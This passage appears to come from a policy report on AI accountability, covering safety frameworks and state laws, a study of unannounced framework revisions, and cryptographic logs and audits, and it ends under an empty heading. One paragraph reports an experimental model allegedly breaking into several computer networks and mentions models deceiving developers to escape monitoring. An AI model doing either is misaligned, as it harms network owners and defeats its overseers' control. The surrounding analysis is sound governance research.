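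The larger gap on safety is in whether anyone can check companies' results, rather than in whether companies publish them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM supplied enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none let outsiders reproduce those results.

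### Scoring promises and practices

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments, including one to protect their models' parameters from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the public evidence that the 16 eventual signatories were keeping these commitments. They found the least evidence for the commitment on theft, about which 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024.

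A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their security measures, some for the first time because the index had asked. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so the increase is only approximate. More importantly, neither figure measures security. A company may have guarded its model well without telling anyone, or may have described weak defences in reassuring terms. To learn whether the promise changed anything, somebody would have to try to break in, or inspect the defences before and after.

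Companies can reasonably object that describing their defences helps thieves. Wan and colleagues reply that the level of detail they ask for would weaken security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google apparently agree, since both answered this question while refusing to answer others on security grounds. The promise to the White House also specified no penalty, so a company that broke it risked little more than a bad score.

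The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, tries to grade safety itself in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gives companies letter grades on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. The experts judge whether a company's policies are any good, which the transparency index leaves out by design. But they work mainly from public documents and the companies' replies to a questionnaire, so a company can still improve its grade by explaining itself better. A change in grade may also reflect a new policy on paper, and companies can weaken their safety frameworks as well as strengthen them.

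### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or rank staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the audit and disclose in the job listing that it uses the tool.

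For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that many employers that complied had buried the information among other disclosures or written it in legal jargon. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed audits from just 25 companies.

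The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. The title *Null Compliance* refers to the fact that a missing audit might mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

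Employers can use this discretion to avoid an audit. According to Columbia News Service, the duty falls on employers that rely solely on AI to screen applicants, so a company could keep a recruiter nominally involved and conclude that it needs no audit. Companies that expect a bad result have the most reason to do this, so the published audits probably come disproportionately from employers with little to fear. An employer with a biased tool can stay silent without arousing suspicion, like the firms in the unravelling example that passed as untested.

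The same ambiguity hampered enforcement, because the city depended on employers to reveal that the law applied to them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

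The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Those 17 are not established violations, but the difference suggests that the department missed cases it could have pursued. The fines, $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, are small for a large employer unless the city counts each day as a separate violation.

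A legislature could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. The regulator could then draw conclusions from a missing audit on an employer's website, and a false statement would be an offence in itself. The equivalent for frontier AI would be to require a company that treats a model as exempt from a law's duties to declare this and give its reasons.

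The city department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter enforcement should produce more published audits, but it might not make hiring fairer, because Local Law 144 sets no limit on how much bias an audited tool may show. An employer can post a bad result and keep using the tool, though the result may help a rejected applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law.

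## Frontier safety frameworks: what the law requires and how the documents are revised

Frontier developers promise in their safety frameworks to act on bad test results. Employers made no such promise when they published audits under New York City's hiring law, so one that kept its software after a bad audit broke no promise. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta promised not to release a model externally if tests showed that it would give someone significant help towards a catastrophe. Meta specified what it would test, what result would count as too dangerous, and what it would then do.

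A framework therefore resembles a preregistered study, in which the researcher also states in advance the test and what result will decide the question. A framework also commits the developer to act if the result is bad, which scientists don't normally do when they preregister a study.

In other ways a framework is looser than a preregistration. Its thresholds are usually general, and the company controls the document. A scientist can't edit a dated registration, only explain a departure from it, but a developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold can rewrite the threshold and post the new version. Anyone who then compares the model with the current framework will find that the company complied. A framework can restrain a developer only if weakening it has consequences, such as bad publicity or an official inquiry, and there will be none if nobody notices the change.

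### What the laws require

California made frameworks compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to publish a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of third-party assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card.

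The law requires companies to comply with the frameworks they write and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Breaking a promise in a framework is now illegal, which is probably the biggest change from the voluntary system. The law does not tell companies what to test or what score is too high.

Some of the most important information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a company must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual report on incidents.

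New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's in a few places. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident and must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and must approve any schedule for internal-risk summaries other than every three months. As in California, these summaries and the incident reports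 are exempt from public-records requests.

Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must check every year whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules address the worry that a company will pay for a lenient certifier, though the company still chooses the auditor. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of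 the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the compulsory AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code, saying that it could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but the Act still applies to Meta. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks for a plan closer to preregistration than anything in the American laws. A company must say when it will run extra tests, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk calls for. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

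A regulator could later check such an estimate against what happened, but the public mostly can't. The full framework goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Companies need to publish only high-level summaries, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

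| Rules | In force | What the public sees | What only government sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, reasons for material changes, report on each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
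| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted annual audit | As in New York | As in New York |
| EU, Code of Practice under the AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Summaries, when needed | Full framework and its updates, reports on models, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size, and far below the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. SB 53 does set its own penalty, unlike California's training-data law. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California also lets employees who assess safety risks sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a problem.

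All four sets of rules let a company change its framework. The states require the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. This seems to allow a company to loosen a threshold, release a model the same day, and publish the new wording 30 days later. The EU code calls for a changelog describing "how and why" the company updated the framework. None of these rules requires a list of every commitment that changed.

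### Counting silent revisions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this change a reader could learn about from the companies themselves. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the frameworks of 12 developers, and stored each file with a cryptographic fingerprint so that anyone can detect a later alteration. Seven of the 12 had published at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from these companies in four steps:

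1. List every commitment in the earlier version, meaning any statement that the company must, will, aims to or may do something.
2. Find its counterpart in the later version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. List the new commitments too.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.
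4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and decide whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The comparison covered 710 commitments. Zhu counted a material change as announced if the answer in the last step was yes. A change was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or commitments of that type, but not what had happened to it, and silent if the account mentioned neither. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the account. The strict reading counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient reading does not.

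For eight of the 12 pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. They contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The rates are therefore:

strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64%

lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so no rate can be calculated for them. If all 88 material changes in those pairs counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71%. The latest of these revisions, in June 2026, made 44 material changes. California's duty to justify material modifications was already in force. If it applied to this revision, xAI should have published its reasons, but Zhu found none.

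### How one threshold changed

A threshold change in Google DeepMind's framework is an example of a partial announcement. In version 2.0, a model reached the critical level for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development so much that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, changed the first phrase to "has been used" and the second to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

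The new wording omits the number and the fixed baseline. Suppose AI progress had averaged one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, then reached 1.6 units in one year and 2.4 in the next. The latest rate would be more than double the old baseline, which would clearly cross the threshold, but only 50% faster than the previous year. The company could argue that the previous year is now part of history and that a 50% increase is not substantial.

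The new version also omits the word "can". In a note on this change, Zhu mentions only the missing number, but the missing word may matter more. The old wording required the company to act once a model was able to speed up research this much, while the new wording, read literally, applies only after the model has done so.

DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of these levels. Readers could tell from this that some definitions had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer, so DeepMind had partly announced the weakening that Zhu recorded.

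### What companies announced and what they left out

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, the 230 make up just under half of the total. Zhu gives every commitment the same weight, so a new promise to hold an annual meeting counts as much as a lost promise to pause training. Neither figure therefore shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

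Developers publicly disclosed some of the most serious weakenings of their frameworks. Meta stated in its changelog that the consequence of a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so the promise described above no longer holds in its original form. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026, it explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Developers made other weakenings without mentioning them. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. The next version made outside evaluation discretionary, but this change is not among the 12 items in the changelog.

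On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). This gap is the study's most worrying result, but it nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to mention the two kinds of change, but they were more likely to describe a weakening too vaguely for a reader to recognise it.

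There were also only eight revisions to compare. On the strict reading, a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings was silent in seven of them. If the direction of a change had no effect on whether it was silent, this would happen in at least seven of the eight about 4% of the time. But one comparison includes only two strengthenings, and three others include only four each.

Zhu does not infer that companies hid anything. One explanation is that the people who write a changelog remember the themes they meant to change and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why changelogs omit many changes, but not why they would omit weakenings more often. Zhu thinks such an imbalance better fits a pattern known from research on organisations, which tend to describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Staff who write the announcement and are proud of the new policies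 can do this without planning to deceive anyone.

Longer accounts of revisions were not more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, omitted 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

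Only a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, showed all the changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced one of those five revisions in full. Its redline marked all five material changes, but the two accompanying written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label, mostly to correct typing errors or links. But Meta's replacement removed the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so it no longer applied to models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

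### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the only person who judged the changes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first round, and every check on the coding also used Claude models. This is awkward because 165 of the 392 changes are Anthropic's own revisions. The models applied rules that Zhu had written, so their agreement shows that the rules are fairly clear, but not that they are right.

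This agreement was limited on the most important question, whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. When two models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on this question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, the distinction that determines the strict rate. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the disagreement changes the result by only a few percentage points.

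The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate hardly changed. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a whole section of a framework counts as announced whenever the company announces at least one change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is high. A bank may leave out just as much when it describes changes to its terms and conditions. But the finding that companies' accounts of their revisions miss many material changes holds under every check in the paper, and Zhu has published the passages behind each judgement so that others can recheck it.

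The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect (92 of 153 changes) and 67% afterwards (160 of 239). This doesn't show that the law failed or made things worse, because the comparison covers only three revisions before and five after, and the later group includes companies that are not in the earlier one. Of the two companies with revisions in both groups, DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48% and Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. The law also requires only a justification, which a company can supply without identifying each change.

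### Why frameworks change, and a rule for showing it

Developers can reply that a framework has to change as people learn more. They wrote the early versions before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and some thresholds were guesses. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress, so DeepMind's "2x" threshold may have been more precise than any test could support. A company that kept a bad threshold to look consistent could waste effort on the wrong risk. The law also provides for revision, since SB 53 requires an annual review and the EU code calls for frameworks to remain state of the art.

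This also means that a weakening in Zhu's sense need not reduce safety. Microsoft, for instance, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least once every 12 months. Zhu counts this as a weakening because Microsoft has promised to do less, but the change may well have no effect on safety.

The reply is a good defence of changing a framework, but not of leaving the changes out of the changelog. Companies should declare even justified changes, as researchers should when they switch outcomes in a medical trial. If a company has learned that a threshold was wrong, it can list the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. Readers need this list to judge whether the company changed the threshold because it learned something or because its promise had become inconvenient.

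Zhu therefore proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline would satisfy the duty. This reform seems unusually easy to adopt, because software can mark the differences between two files in seconds and the redline reveals only what is already in the published versions. Zhu acknowledges that a redline marks a new comma as clearly as a deleted commitment and doesn't show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker, so a company could hide important changes among trivial ones.

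Outsiders can check a changelog against the text only if the old versions also stay available. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework whose changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could already calculate a silent revision rate for each company that signed the code, because signatories must send it every update within five business days.

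For everyone else, volunteers and non-profits do the checking. Zhu points to the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose AI Policy Watchtower records changes to the wording of AI companies' policies, announced or not. A journalist or regulator can learn of a change from its log within days. Zhu's method is slower but shows how common such edits are.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about whether the rules were clear, and the group said that if they were not, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but the magazine reported an investigation only as a possibility.

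Because the framework was published, an outside group with no special access could make this allegation by comparing what the company did with what it had promised, much as the COMPare team did with medical trials. But the company writes the framework, interprets it, and can reword it afterwards. A preregistered plan that specified a test and a score would leave less to argue about.

A later case shows how narrow the duty to report incidents is. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI after an experimental model allegedly gained unauthorised access to several computer networks in July 2026, including a days-long breach involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes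 death or injury. A cyberattack counts if it is part of a catastrophe, and deception by a model counts if the model uses it to escape its developer's monitoring and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A model's break-in at another company might meet none of these conditions if it hurt no one. Even if OpenAI had to file a report, the public could not request it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that signed the code in Europe must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure. If such a report led the Commission to investigate a company, disclosure would have led to official action, as supporters of transparency hope. But the investigation might also lead other companies to say less about their failures, unless the Commission treated companies that stay silent more harshly than those that come forward.

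No fine under any of these laws seems to have become public by early December 2026, but New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force and the Commission had been able to fine companies for only four months. The American laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

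### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, makes the case for California's approach. It argues that detailed rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that officials can learn from and use in later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say.

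On this view, the law is mainly meant to inform, and any discipline will come largely from later laws. It would therefore be unfair to judge SB 53 a failure just because companies have not changed their conduct within a year. But Zhu's results matter even by this standard, because officials who read only a company's justification will miss many of the changes and may draw the wrong lesson.

Singer and colleagues call the law a first step. They say California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject: one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

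Some critics think the law requires too little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He is right about the content of the plans, since a company could comply with a framework that promises very little. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a company could meet most of their requirements with a single framework, but other critics think the states require too much, or that companies should not face different rules in each state.

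Verification is the weakest part of California's system so far. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use third-party assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or set up a body to inspect models. The EU has more power to check models but may have too few staff to do it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

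Illinois's audits should help from 2028, because the auditor will compare a company's conduct with its framework and report any material deviation. But the auditor will use the framework in force at the time of the audit, so if a company quietly drops a commitment in 2027, the auditor will have no reason to check whether the company still keeps it.

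## Tamper-evident records: what cryptography can and cannot prove

An auditor checking what a company promised last year needs a copy of the document that the company can't have altered since. Anyone comparing a safety test with its plan needs the same assurance about the plan. Cryptographers can provide it reliably and with little computation. Newer methods are meant to prove more, for example that a model achieved the score in its system card, without revealing the model. These methods are much slower, and researchers have tried them only on fairly small models.

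### Sealing a confidential plan

A cryptographic hash function is a formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called its hash. The common function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

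A developer can use a hash to commit itself to a confidential test plan:

1. It writes the plan and publishes only the hash.
2. It runs the test.
3. It publishes the plan, or shows it to a regulator.
4. The reader computes the plan's hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the developer has not changed so much as a comma.

Hashing the plan keeps it secret only if nobody can guess it. Suppose a rival knows the standard wording of the plan and lacks only the danger threshold, a whole percentage from 0 to 100. The rival can hash all 101 versions in under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random value to the plan before hashing it, and reveals that value along with the plan. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, avoided a similar leak in their sealed research records by not hashing a list of sensitive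 words, since outsiders could have tested guesses against the hash.

Even with the random value, a developer can commit to several plans. For example, it could publish ten hashes, one for each plan with a threshold of 10%, 20% and so on to 100%. If the model then scores 34%, the developer reveals the 40% plan, and the hash matches. A registry could prevent this by listing every commitment under the developer's name and requiring the developer to open them all by a deadline. The developer would also have to name its registry in advance. Otherwise, it could keep the other nine hashes somewhere else.

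A hash also contains no date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a language model, gives the hash of a plan that its researchers froze on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only their private repository records the time. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, comes with 15 hashed planning documents. It says the hashes show only that the documents are unaltered, and the evidence for their timing is the dates written in them. Researchers can fix this by publishing the hash somewhere they do not control.

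Even when a plan has an independent date, researchers may have run the test before registering it. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) partly addresses this by registering the plan's hash, then combining it with a random value drawn later to generate the random numbers for the final run. Nobody could have done that exact run before registration, because its random numbers did not exist yet. Similar runs with other numbers could still have shown roughly what to expect, so the method prevents researchers from picking a lucky run but not from knowing the likely result.

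### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Such logs usually combine hashes in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a developer's log has four entries: a test plan, a failed test, a waiver and a release. Following the method in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the operator does this:

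1. It hashes each entry, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄.
3. It hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get a single hash, the tree head.
4. It signs the tree head and publishes it.

If the developer later rewrites the failed test, *h*₂ changes, and so do *h*₁₂ and the tree head. Changing any other entry would also change the tree head, so its 32 bytes are enough to detect tampering anywhere in the list.

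To prove that the failed test is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The reader hashes the entry to get *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ to get *h*₁₂, combines that with *h*₃₄, and checks that the result is the published tree head. The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. For about a million entries (2²⁰), it takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

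An operator could still rewrite an old entry, recompute the whole tree and publish a new head. The new tree would look sound, so only someone who had kept an old head could detect the change. Suppose the log had three entries when an outside monitor saved its head, the hash of *h*₁₂ and *h*₃. After the operator adds a fourth entry, the monitor asks for *h*₁₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. The first two must reproduce the saved head, and all three must produce the new one. If the operator has changed any of the first three entries, it can't supply values that pass both checks.

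A dishonest operator might instead show one log to the regulator and another to the public. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, states that its auditing methods do not catch this and that users therefore have to trust each log to some extent. Monitors can reduce the risk by comparing the heads they receive. Because the operator signs every head, two different heads for the same number of entries would prove that it had cheated.

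A log that stores only hashes doesn't preserve the documents. If Anthropic had logged hashes of the compliance framework versions it later withdrew, anyone with an old copy could prove it was genuine, but nobody could use the log to recover a version that hadn't been saved.

### Certificate Transparency

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the bank. In 2011 hackers used the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs in which authorities record the certificates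 they issue. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

In September 2015 Google found an unauthorized certificate for google.com, issued by a certificate authority belonging to the security company Symantec (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more in the Certificate Transparency logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Its first count had covered less than 1% of the total. Without the logs, Google would have had no easy way to tell that the count was wrong.

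Browser makers could punish Symantec because no authority can sell certificates that the main browsers reject. Google demanded that Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016, and said that Chrome might display warnings for any that broke its logging policy. In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list drew attention to further questionable certificates. Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec announced that it would sell the business to its competitor DigiCert (Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017)).

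That threat still influences what authorities disclose. In April 2026, DigiCert announced that it would log all its public certificates from June, including test certificates, citing Chrome's policy. This is good evidence that a gatekeeper can make companies keep a public record, but it does not show how much more carefully they issue certificates because of that record.

Public logs also help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address service run by Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but its alerts did not cover this kind. It learned of the problem only when outsiders reported it in September 2025, after twice mishandling direct reports. Microsoft, whose software trusted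 Fina, began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but called the detection lucky because many programs other than browsers accept unlogged certificates.

### Signed models, and models behind a website

Signed releases are the AI method closest to everyday use. The developer hashes every file of a model and signs a manifest of the hashes, so anyone who downloads the model can check that its files are the ones the developer published. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that works for models of any size. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

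A signature does not show how the developer made the model or whether the model is safe. OpenSSF, the industry group behind the standard, hopes to add details such as the sources of the training data. The signature would then prove who made a statement about the data, but not that the statement is true.

Most people use frontier models through a website or app, so they have no model files to check. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Each response came with a code for the configuration that produced it. Each name had between 37 and 223 different codes, including the dated names, which should refer to a fixed version. A new code can reflect a change in hardware or software rather than a new model. Customers can't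 tell which of these changed, so they can't confirm that they are using the model that passed a published safety test.

### Proofs about training data

The simplest training record is a ledger, such as the one *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes. It records hashes of the training documents, which documents were used at each step, and fingerprints of the model's parameters during training. Nobody can alter it afterwards without detection, but according to the paper, the ledger does not verify that the training took place as recorded. For example, a developer could train on a pirated book and leave it out of the ledger.

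A zero-knowledge proof can verify the training itself, letting a reader check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the private data that went into it. Producing these proofs is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves each step of training, took 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would need about 2.8 years of proving time, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

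*ZKPROV* (2025) links a finished language model to an authorised dataset through signed metadata and a commitment to the model's parameters, without proving every training step. Skipping those steps makes the proof far more practical, but anyone relying on it must trust whoever vouched for the dataset.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even a perfect proof about the data would not show how the model behaves. The survey also argues that randomness in training usually makes it impossible, even in principle, to check a model against its training process. That claim is probably too strong, since Liang and colleagues cite work that makes training repeatable enough for an auditor to rerun it.

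### Audits inside secure hardware

A developer may refuse to give an auditor its model, while the auditor may refuse to give the developer the test questions in case the company trains on them. Both could load their files into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype:

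1. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software it is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. The hardware runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. A public log records the signed result. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one in the audit, provided that it also runs in secure hardware.

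The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The secure hardware was so limited that they had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 51%. The secure machine processed 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for an ordinary graphics processor. At those speeds, an audit of 10 million tokens would take about nine weeks on one secure machine and 14 hours on the graphics processor.

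The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. At the paper's prices, the secure version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics processor $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with built-in security to reduce the overhead to about five times. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

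### Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores

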